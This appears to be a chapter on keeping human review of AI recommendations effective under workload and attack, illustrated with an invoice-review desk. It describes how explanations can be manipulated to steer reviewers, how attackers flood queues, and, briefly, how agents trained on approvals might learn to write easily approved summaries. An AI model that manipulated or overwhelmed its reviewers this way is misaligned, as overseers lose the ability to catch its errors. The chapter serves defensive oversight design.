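The organisation can affect whether anyone notices a wrong output through its choices about when the AI's recommendation appears, what evidence is shown beside it, how long the reviewer works without a break, and whether a colleague also checks the case. Experiments support some design changes, while others are backed mostly by plausible reasoning. Almost all of them take up reviewers' time, which an attacker may already be trying to exhaust.

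### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing means designing a decision step so that people can't act on habit alone. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor might have to rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forms of it with 199 online workers.

Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave advice with an explanation, but one time in four it overlooked the right ingredient and suggested replacing another. Some participants saw the advice immediately, some after a 30-second wait, and some only if they clicked a button. Others answered first, then saw the advice and could revise their answer. The table shows which ingredient people chose to remove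 when the AI was wrong.

| | Followed the wrong advice | Found the right ingredient | Made a different mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice shown immediately | 64% | 8% | 27% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% | 26% |
| No AI | – | 49% | 51% |

The three forcing designs raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 36% to 52% (p = 0.003). But people with no AI found the right ingredient far more often, so the wrong advice still misled many who would have been right alone. The designs did not differ significantly from each other, so on this evidence an organisation can choose the cheapest.

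Across all the questions, participants found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Since they did better with forcing when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right, at roughly 67% compared with 72%. This trade-off helps little if the AI errs at random, but it helps more against an attacker, who can target the cases where a wrong output does the most harm.

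A real review team might benefit less. The researchers excluded 49 of their 260 recruits for repeatedly picking ingredients that weren't on the plate. A workplace can't exclude its careless reviewers, who most need a forcing design. The AI also made frequent errors in the experiment, which gave participants a reason to stay suspicious. On the full task of choosing both ingredients, forcing significantly helped only people who enjoy demanding thinking. When the AI was wrong, their success rate rose from 2% to 11%.

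Participants found the forcing designs more complex but didn't like or trust them significantly less. A hurried reviewer can defeat each of the three by entering the same first answer every time, looking at a phone during the pause, or clicking the button immediately.

### Forcing designs under a deadline

Buçinca and colleagues set no deadline. In the larger alien-medicine experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, answering before seeing the AI's suggestion reduced overreliance by 15 percentage points with timers and 5 without. The groups were small, but the result favours answering first on short, self-contained cases.

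Longer work may be different. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to write a reasoned decision on a civic question, using documents that varied in relevance and trustworthiness. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes and could use a language model throughout, only in the first third of the time, only in the last third, or not at all. People who started without the model wrote better essays than those who had it from the start when they had 30 minutes, but worse essays when they had 10.

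This experiment didn't measure whether people catch wrong recommendations, so it doesn't contradict the puzzle results. It does suggest that answering first works only if people have enough time to form a judgement. A clerk may be able to tell in 20 seconds whether an invoice looks right, but a doctor with four minutes for a thick file may have no opinion worth recording and would be forced to guess. An organisation also can't find the right arrangement by asking people how well they think they did, because participants' ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the groups.

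*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) also provides counter-evidence, from writing tasks. In the study, 34 people wrote support answers from a reference document, with help from a language model that sometimes invented information. The researchers tried designs based on highlighting text, writing an answer before seeing the AI's, and reading first. These improved the answers overall but didn't significantly reduce the harm from the invented information. Some participants wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's text to it, even when the two conflicted.

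With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. But the copied text shows that a forcing design can fail when reviewers write free-text notes, because they can keep both answers. A form that makes them choose one, and give a reason if they change their mind, would prevent this. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which is about AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and make people perform worse, so adding ever more steps isn't the solution.

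None of these experiments tested a forcing design against an attacker who chose the errors, or with a queue that kept growing. Defenders therefore have some evidence about how these designs perform under mild time pressure, but almost none about how they perform under deliberate overload.

### Showing independent evidence and changes

A reviewer who sees only the AI's recommendation has nothing to compare it with. At the invoice desk, the screen could show the purchase order and the delivery record beside the score. If a false invoice listed services that nobody ordered, the reviewer would see an empty space where those records should be.

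The closest experiment is the drone study by Elfar and colleagues, but all its participants had the camera picture, so it doesn't show how much the extra evidence helped. Such a comparison also works only if the attacker can't alter both sources. For example, a delivery record from the desk's own warehouse is useful evidence, unlike a delivery confirmation uploaded by the supplier.

Reviewers under pressure may read the score and ignore the records. Software can reduce this risk by comparing amounts and order numbers, leaving people to investigate mismatches. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) similarly recommend automatic checks for properties that don't require judgement.

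Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that an AI agent finish a logical unit of work and then show the reviewer a "diff", a display of what has changed, so that the reviewer doesn't have to search through everything that stayed the same. For a change of bank details, the desk could show the old and new account numbers side by side, which should take no longer to read than the current screen. The researchers did not test how many errors such displays help people catch.

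An attacker could hide a harmful change among dozens of trivial ones, or spread it over several small edits that each look harmless. Software should put changes to payment details at the top and compare the current record with the last version that a person verified, not just with the previous version. It should also find changes by comparing stored records rather than relying on the AI model to point them out, because an attacker may be able to make the model highlight the wrong things, as in the medical scenario by Tag and colleagues.

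The display should show what an AI agent did, not what it planned to do. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent's actions matched its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

### Do explanations help?

In their 2025 position paper, Fan and colleagues propose letting people ask an AI system to explain a recommendation so they can judge whether its reasoning is plausible and notice inconsistencies. They think this may make subtle manipulation harder but did not test it. Two experiments with altered or persuasive explanations suggest explanations could also make manipulation easier.

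Li and Yin, in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, used explanations that score how much each detail of a case contributed to the AI's answer. Participants predicted people's incomes, predicted whether defendants would reoffend, or judged whether texts were biased or toxic. The attack had three steps:

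1. The researchers recorded how 42 to 80 people per task responded to the AI's recommendations and explanations, with 15 decisions each. They trained a neural network to predict these decisions, and it was right 65–79% of the time.
2. They chose target decisions that would treat two groups differently. For defendants, the target was to predict that Black people would reoffend and white people would not.
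3. Starting from random scores, software adjusted each explanation until the network predicted the target decision. The scores still had to support the AI's actual recommendation.

The researchers then showed these manipulated explanations to 310 new people and ordinary ones to 603 others. Both groups saw the same AI predictions. The manipulated explanations made decisions significantly less fair in three of the four tasks, with weaker evidence in the toxicity task (p < 0.1). Participants rated the manipulated explanations as no less transparent or useful than the ordinary ones.

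Li and Yin used two measures of fairness in each task, so one of the weaker results could be due to chance. They also measured bias between groups, which is different from accepting a false invoice. Still, the attack required no access to the AI model, only 630 to 1,200 recorded decisions per task and a way to change the model's explanations. The invoice desk logs 480 individual checks a day, so a stolen log covering three days would contain that many.

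The same technique can improve people's decisions. When Li and Yin adjusted explanations to steer participants towards the answer that best combined human and AI judgement, accuracy rose in three of the four tasks. *Adjust for Trust* also found that explanations can improve decisions. But readers may not notice when someone has manipulated an explanation for another purpose.

The other experiment is Fan and colleagues' 2026 study of persuasive explanations. Its 205 participants each rated their trust in 40 AI answers, of which 30 were wrong. The study's main finding, that people trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones, applies only to the roughly 65% of ratings that participants said they had based on the explanation.

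| | Trust in wrong answers (out of 7) | Trust in right answers (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| People judged by the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| People judged by their own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions, however people judged | 3.69 | 4.98 |

Across the whole study, people trusted wrong answers about 0.4 points less than right ones, but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more. Explanations therefore seem least reliable as a check when reviewers can't judge the answer themselves and most want an explanation.

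The study has weaknesses. Sorting the ratings by the reason people gave may have put many of the errors they noticed in the "own knowledge" group, which would make explanations look more dangerous than they are. Participants never saw the same wrong answers without an explanation, so the study can't show how much trust the explanations added. The main analysis treats all the ratings as independent, even though each person gave 40, which overstates the certainty of the results.

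An explanation is more useful if it points to something the reviewer can check elsewhere, so "Purchase order 4417 covers this amount" is better than "this invoice fits the supplier's normal pattern". Fan and colleagues propose checking every number and citation automatically and labelling any that the system can't verify, though they haven't tested this either. A busy reviewer may still read a fluent explanation instead of the records. For expensive cases, the desk could hide the explanation until the reviewer has looked at the records and entered a first answer.

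### Breaks, rotation and fading skills

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the current design of AI agents weakens the abilities that people need to oversee them. Agents produce plans, actions and results faster than people can read them. Users also have their own work to finish, so they start approving requests out of habit. As the agent does more of the task, users get less practice. When something goes wrong, they may no longer have the skill or knowledge of the situation to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an "irony of automation" in 1983.

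Training could make the problem worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work, an agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries because tired people approve them.

Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment, so their argument rests on other people's research. They cite work that links AI use to weaker critical thinking and loss of skill, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They also cite developers' own accounts of struggling to stay attentive. This evidence makes their concern plausible, but writing an essay differs from reviewing an agent's work, and self-reports don't measure the share of errors that reviewers catch. They describe the training problem as a potential feedback loop and don't claim that anyone has observed all of it. Their claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" is therefore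 still a hypothesis about what happens to reviewers over months or years.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but only long-term studies can show whether people adapt.

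Separately from this evidence, they recommend enforced breaks, regular practice without AI, sharing long jobs among several people, and moving people between tasks or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Breaks should reduce fatigue, and practice should preserve the skill to recognise a wrong output. They did not measure how much either would raise the catch rate.

Breaks may not help people much when their attention is divided between tasks, as in the flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues. Switching between assisted and unassisted cases could increase reliance on the AI in the assisted ones, as irregular advice did in the untimed group studied by Swaroop and colleagues. Whole mornings or days without AI might avoid this increase, but an organisation would have to test whether they do.

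When the queue grows, managers are likely to cancel breaks and send everyone back to the quickest method. A flooding attack would then leave reviewers most tired when they most need to be alert. The organisation can prevent this by counting breaks as unavailable time when it calculates capacity, and by training people to cover for reviewers on break.

### Why two reviewers can fail together

Adding a second reviewer can reduce losses from false invoices. If each reviewer catches 80% of false invoices and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4% (20% × 20%). The expected loss from a false €15,000 invoice then falls from €3,000 to €600.

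But two reviewers who see the same screen don't make independent mistakes, because the same reassuring score, persuasive explanation or forged purchase order can mislead both. Suppose that some false invoices look right to anyone using that screen, and that the reviewers' other mistakes are independent. Each reviewer still misses 20% of false invoices overall.

| False invoices that nobody could spot on that screen | Both reviewers miss | Expected loss |
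|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | €600 |
| 10% | 11% | €1,700 |
| 15% | 15% | €2,300 |
| 20% | 20% | €3,000 |

In the last row, the second reviewer adds nothing. An attacker who learns what appears on the screen can design an invoice to fool anyone who relies on that display.

Fan and colleagues (2025) note that groups may reinforce reliance on AI, and that false information could spread through shared interfaces or majority opinion. They describe this as an open problem.

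Each reviewer may also check less carefully because someone else will look. If each catches only 55% of false invoices, together they miss about 20%, the same share as one careful person would. Direct evidence that pairs help is weak, and adding a second searcher was one of the remedies that failed when Wolfe and colleagues tested how people search for rare targets.

A second check works better when the second person records their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation or the first person's decision, and uses different evidence if possible. When the queue is long, a second reviewer who can see that a colleague has approved a case may simply add their signature. For a change of bank details, one person could examine the request while the other phones the supplier on the number already on file. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that the reviewer should not be someone who benefits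 from an approval.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include certain systems used in hiring, credit decisions and biometric identification. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system makes recommendations for human decisions.

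The article doesn't set a minimum catch rate or review time, or require any particular forcing design. Warning reviewers about automation bias may not achieve much on its own, and is probably less effective than intervening at the moment of decision. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which such interventions improved diagnoses more than teaching doctors about bias did.

Article 14 adds a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The organisation using the system can't act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. It also doesn't cover systems that only confirm someone's claimed identity,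 such as a passport gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo.

The article doesn't require the second person to be unaware of the first person's answer, so two people could arguably comply by looking at the same match and score on the same screen. That would provide less protection than the rule appears to offer.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July delayed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, high-risk duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including biometrics, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

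Compliance may be hardest for AI agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that people may be unable to monitor agents that act at superhuman speed, and that a stop switch may not help after an irreversible action. Effective oversight can also be so burdensome that it removes the benefit of letting an agent work alone.

### What the designs cost a busy desk

The invoice desk normally uses 75% of its reviewers' capacity. The table shows the results of the earlier queueing formula for several designs, using invented but plausible times.

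| Design | Utilisation | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| Current checks | 75% | 2 minutes |
| Five-minute break every hour, taken in turns | 82% | 3 minutes |
| One check in ten done without AI, taking three minutes | 83% | 4 minutes |
| Independent evidence that takes 10 seconds to read | 83% | 4 minutes |
| First answer that adds 15 seconds | 88% | 6 minutes |
| Pause that adds 30 seconds | 100% | Keeps growing |
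| Second reviewer for ten cases an hour | 88% | 5 minutes |
| Second reviewer for every case | 150% | Keeps growing |

On a normal day, the desk has time for most of these designs if it adopts only one. But if an attacker caused sixteen extra checks an hour, the desk would just keep up using its current checks, and adding any one of the new designs would make the queue grow without limit. Each design may help reviewers catch more errors, but it also uses the spare capacity that protects the desk from flooding.

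Some of the extra time can be avoided. Hiding the AI's score for the first 30 seconds of a 90-second check adds no time if the reviewer spends those seconds reading the invoice. The desk can also limit the slower designs to the cases that matter most. Asking for a first answer on only the ten largest invoices an hour would raise utilisation to 77%, leaving just enough time for the sixteen extra checks.

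Changes of bank details are rare enough that the desk can require a first answer, a phone call and an independent second reviewer for every one. Managers shouldn't have the option to skip these steps, even when the queue is long, because doing so would save only a few minutes.

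## Testing and monitoring reviewers' performance under load

The queueing formula shows when the invoice desk will run out of reviewing time, but not how many false invoices the reviewers miss before then. To measure that, the desk has to plant false invoices of its own.

Many airports use a similar method called threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener spots it, and tells the screener straight away. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The X-ray machines had no automatic explosive detection, so the results show how well people search but not how readily they accept a machine's wrong answer.

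### A test procedure

1. Decide what counts as a miss. At the invoice desk, it could be any planted invoice that a reviewer approves and nobody stops before the evening payment run. A reviewer who holds the invoice for an unrelated reason, such as a missing date, has protected the money without noticing the fraud, so the desk should count those cases separately.
2. Make the errors realistic. The screen should show the AI recommending payment, and the invoice should resemble one that a fraudster would send.
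3. Make sure no money can leave. The payment system should block planted invoices by itself, from a list that reviewers can't see, and the bank account on them should belong to the company. Afterwards, the tester removes them from the supplier's history and from any data used to train the AI.
4. Insert them at random, at the same rate per hundred cases in quiet and busy hours. If busy hours had a higher rate, false invoices would be less rare there, and this alone could raise the catch rate.
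5. For each one, record the reviewer, the type of case, the number of checks that hour, the time since the last break and any other work under way. Count wrongly held sound invoices too, because the desk needs them to calculate sensitivity and criterion.
6. Agree when to stop. The desk might end the test if a planted invoice gets past the payment block or if real payments fall behind.

Airports take similar precautions. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), a field study of longer shifts, reports that staff rescreened every bag whose X-ray image had included a projected threat. The aviation authorities allowed the study on condition that the researchers monitored detection and stopped at once if security was at risk.

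Realistic test cases are hard to make. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 test images. The screeners judged about a third unrealistic, for example because the object seemed to pass through another item or because no terrorist would leave a gun on top of a small purse. They judged 65% of the images of loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8% of the images of a bag. A team that checks invoices could make a similar mistake by planting absurd sums or misspelt company names. Still, a few planted errors should go into cases that look simple, or reviewers may learn to relax on those cases.

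The test should also include valid invoices that the AI wrongly advises against paying. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes recruitment processes in which managers carefully considered successful candidates but rejected low-scoring ones with a click. An average across both groups would hide this difference.

In its audit guidance, *Human review*, the regulator ICO expects organisations to write down the sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance before they test. One option it lists is "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information.

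### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose the reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, or 80%. With so few tests, the true rate could be quite different. A standard 95% interval, known as Wilson's, is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the measured catch rate, *n* is the number of planted errors and *z* is 1.96. Here it gives 0.78 ± 0.11, or about 67% to 89%.

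Comparing two periods takes more tests. If *q* is the catch rate in quiet periods and *b* the rate in busy ones, the number of planted errors needed in each is roughly

7.85 × [*q*(1 − *q*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] ÷ (*q* − *b*)²

The 7.85 comes from two common choices: a 5% risk of a false alarm when the rates are equal and an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting a real difference. For a fall from 80% to 65%, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.0225, or about 135.

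| Catch rate in quiet periods | Catch rate in busy periods | Planted errors needed in each |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 79 |
| 80% | 65% | 135 |
| 80% | 70% | 290 |
| 80% | 75% | 1,091 |

A review team that planted only 50 test cases in each period would miss a real fall in the detection rate from 80% to 65% about three times in five. A small test that finds "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that reviewers cope well with pressure.

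The number of busy hours determines how long the test takes. Suppose the desk has ten busy hours a week, with 76 checks an hour, and plants errors in 2% of those checks. That gives about 15 planted errors a week, so reaching 135 takes about nine weeks.

The desk will also want to compare types of case and times on shift, but each group soon contains too few planted errors for a precise estimate. Splitting 270 planted errors across three types of case and four parts of the shift leaves about 22 in each group. If reviewers caught 18 of 22, the confidence interval for their catch rate would run from 61% to 93%. It is better to choose one main comparison, usually between quiet and busy periods, and use the others to decide what to test next. Comparisons of early and late hours should use hours with similar workloads, since the rush may always come at the end of the shift.

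The same people should work in both conditions. In the 2023 airport study, screeners' individual catch rates had a standard deviation of seven percentage points, so a seven-point gap between two shifts, each with a different pair of reviewers, would not be unusual even if workload had no effect. The formulas also assume that planted errors are independent, so the desk shouldn't send five near-identical ones in an hour and count them as five.

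### What airports found about load

In that study, 22 screeners worked for up to an hour at a time instead of the usual 20 minutes. Their catch rate fell over the session only when they had many images to inspect per minute. They also worked faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search as time went on, which suggests they had become more willing to clear bags. The researchers couldn't confirm this because they had no false alarm rate. Screeners could stop when they felt tired, so the study may underestimate the decline among people who can't stop.

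Buser and colleagues (2023) describe a similar result from an earlier study by Meuter and Lacherez. When screeners inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, their catch rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. The share of threats they missed therefore more than doubled, from 6% to 13%.

*Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study, found smaller effects. Among 1,482 screeners, a typical increase in workload (one standard deviation) lowered the odds of detection by only about 2%. However, the study averaged workload over each screener's whole day, which would largely hide the effect of a busy half-hour. An organisation testing its own reviewers should measure load over periods of an hour or less.

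Both recent studies found that performance varied far more between screeners than it did with workload or time on task. Helping the weakest reviewers may therefore raise the average catch rate more than reducing the workload would. Reducing the workload still matters against an attacker, who can time an attack for the half-hour when reviewers perform worst.

### Do planted errors make people better at checking?

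Airports use projected threats partly to keep screeners alert, but it is unclear how well this works. Catch rates rose over the four years that Buser and colleagues (2025) studied. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the stored pictures. The study had no comparison group without projected threats, so it can't separate these explanations.

People seem to decide differently when targets are more frequent. In the simulated hour of screening reported in *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (2020), screeners shifted their criterion for stopping a bag when the frequency of threats changed. Planted errors may therefore lead reviewers to stop more invoices, both false and sound. If 2% of doubtful invoices are already false, planting another 2% doubles the rate, so a catch rate measured during a short test may not last afterwards. Keeping the planting rate constant all year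 avoids this problem, because the measured catch rate is then the reviewers' usual rate.

Companies run a comparable test, called a phishing simulation, when they send their own staff fake phishing emails. Many immediately show training material to anyone who falls for one. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) studied more than 14,000 employees over 15 months and found that this training didn't make them more resilient to phishing and could even make them more susceptible. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) found that this combination of testing and training helps by regularly reminding people of the threat. Employees rarely read the material because they lacked time and didn't think it useful, and even the most susceptible fell for phishing because of inattention rather than a lack of knowledge.

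A reviewer who misses a planted invoice may need a lighter workload more than a training course. The desk can test this by comparing the reviewer's results at different workloads.

Immediate feedback can also mislead reviewers. Buser and colleagues (2025) warn that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe after learning that it contains no projected threat. Similarly, a clerk who puts a suspicious invoice on hold and learns that it isn't a test might conclude that it's genuine. A weekly summary avoids this problem, although people may learn less from it. Random timing also matters, because reviewers who expect one planted error each morning may relax after finding it.

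### Signals to watch between tests

Planted errors are too infrequent to show how reviewers are performing at a given time, so the desk should also monitor its ordinary records. Any warning sign in those records can have an innocent explanation.

| Signal | Possible attack | Innocent explanation | Check that helps separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer queue | Someone is flooding the desk | It is quarter end, or a colleague is ill | Compare arrivals with the last quarter end, then see which senders account for any increase |
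| Shorter review times | Decoys are making reviewers rush | The cases are simpler | Compare times for similar cases, and the catch rate on planted errors in those hours |
| Lower override rate (the share of AI recommendations that reviewers reject) | Wrong outputs are getting through | The vendor has improved the AI | Have someone assess a random sample of approved cases without seeing the recommendation |
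| More deferrals from one source | A sender is making the AI unsure | The supplier has a new invoice template | Phone the supplier on the number already on file, and score the same details in both layouts |
| Missed errors cluster in busy periods | An attacker is choosing those hours | Busy reviewers miss more of everything | Compare the cluster with the number that planted errors predict |

Suppose a fifth of invoices arrive in busy hours, and planted errors show a catch rate of 80% in quiet hours and 65% in busy ones. If false invoices arrive at the same times as honest ones, the share of missed ones that come from busy hours should be

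(0.2 × 0.35) ÷ (0.2 × 0.35 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 30%

If an audit finds 20 missed false invoices, about six would be expected to come from busy hours by chance. Twelve or more would come from busy hours by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such audits, so the desk should investigate whether someone is timing the invoices to arrive then. It should first check how many senders were involved, because one fraudster who sent a dozen invoices on a single busy afternoon may not have planned the timing.

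A low override rate can also have legal consequences. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises the regulator's view that monitoring should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. European data protection law may treat these reviewers' decisions as solely automated and subject them to extra restrictions. As with approval prompts, frequent agreement doesn't prove inattention, so the desk should also keep its planted-error results and a log of the reasons for each override.

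Reviewers' own suspicions are another useful signal. Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports helped a large company detect new phishing campaigns quickly, that the extra work was acceptable, and that employees kept reporting over long periods. A two-person desk has fewer people to spot problems, but it could give the whole accounts department a simple way to report odd invoices.

### Decoys that detect an attacker

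A decoy task is meant to lure an attacker, not to test reviewers as planted errors do. After their bird experiment, Lu and colleagues suggested traps of this kind in one sentence of their ethical statement, but didn't test them.

At the invoice desk, a decoy could be a made-up supplier resembling a well-known regular one, with an email address that no honest person has a reason to use. Any invoice or change of bank details in its name would trigger an investigation, however busy the reviewers were. Staff could also run a fixed set of old invoices through the AI every hour and look for changes in the scores. That might reveal tampering with the model, but not a perturbation in an attacker's own invoice.

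Decoys can raise false alarms, for example when someone mistypes an address. An absence of alarms doesn't prove that there is no attack, because an attacker may recognise the decoys or never come across them. The review desk would also need decoys among unfamiliar kinds of case, because those cases suit an attacker who wants a false invoice paid.

### What testing costs

Planted errors take up reviewers' time. On a normal day, planting them at a 2% rate raises utilisation from 75% to 76.5%, which hardly matters. At 76 real checks an hour, the same rate raises utilisation from 95% to 97% and the mean wait from 14 minutes to 23. The desk could instead test reviewers at that workload in a rehearsal with copies of old invoices, but they may behave differently if they know that no supplier is waiting.

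Tests that are too easy overstate how well reviewers catch real threats. In covert tests at the airport in the four-year study, auditors tried to smuggle real prohibited items past screeners, who caught 79% of them, a lower rate than for projected threats. The covert tests may have been harder for reasons other than realism, but Buser and colleagues (2025) still warn against treating a 90% score on projected threats as a 90% catch rate for real ones. If the invoice desk assumed a 90% catch rate but its true rate was 79%, its expected loss from a false €15,000 invoice would be €3,150 rather than €1,500. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%. Scores on projected threats still had some value, because screeners who caught more of them also did better in the covert tests.

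Testing is also a form of staff surveillance, and it can easily be unfair. Buser and colleagues (2025) measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. A reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication, took about 100 tests per screener when the images were hard enough. They recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the screener, and reaching that level took an average of 214 tests in half a year. By the last half-year, scores had bunched near the top, and more than half of the screeners hadn't taken enough tests to reach even 0.7.

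At the invoice desk, a reviewer who catches 80 of 100 planted errors could have a true catch rate of about 71% to 87%. Managers should tell staff that they run tests, report group results by default, limit who can see individual results, and delete those results after a set period. Punishing reviewers for a few misses might lead them to hold every invoice that looks slightly unusual.

Finally, the results would help an attacker choose when to strike. A chart showing that catch rates drop at four o'clock on Fridays needs the same protection as a password, and the desk should fix the drop before circulating the chart. The list of planted invoices also needs protection. If a reviewer catches a real fraud, a dishonest colleague could say it was only a test, so reviewers need someone independent who can confirm whether it was.

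### An acceptance test

An acceptance test uses these measurements to set a limit on the workload. Suppose the invoice desk can tolerate an expected loss of at most €4,500 from a false €15,000 invoice. Reviewers must then catch at least 70% of false invoices. A workload passes only if the lower end of the 95% interval for the catch rate is above 70% and reviewers wrongly hold no more than 10% of sound invoices. The second condition stops a team from passing by holding everything. The results below are invented.

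| Individual checks an hour | Planted errors caught | Catch rate (95% interval) | Sound invoices wrongly held | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 60 | 110 of 135 | 81% (74–87%) | 9% | Pass |
| 61 to 68 | 107 of 135 | 79% (72–85%) | 8% | Pass |
| 69 to 76 | 88 of 135 | 65% (57–73%) | 5% | Fail |
| More than 76 | Not tested | Unknown | Unknown | Fail |

The desk can then write down its limit: "Two trained reviewers using the current software have shown a catch rate of at least 70% on individual checks, at up to 68 checks an hour." This limit corresponds to 85% utilisation and doesn't cover the routine batch. Above 68 checks an hour, the desk should call in help or switch to its reduced service. It should repeat the test whenever the AI system, the review screen or the team changes.
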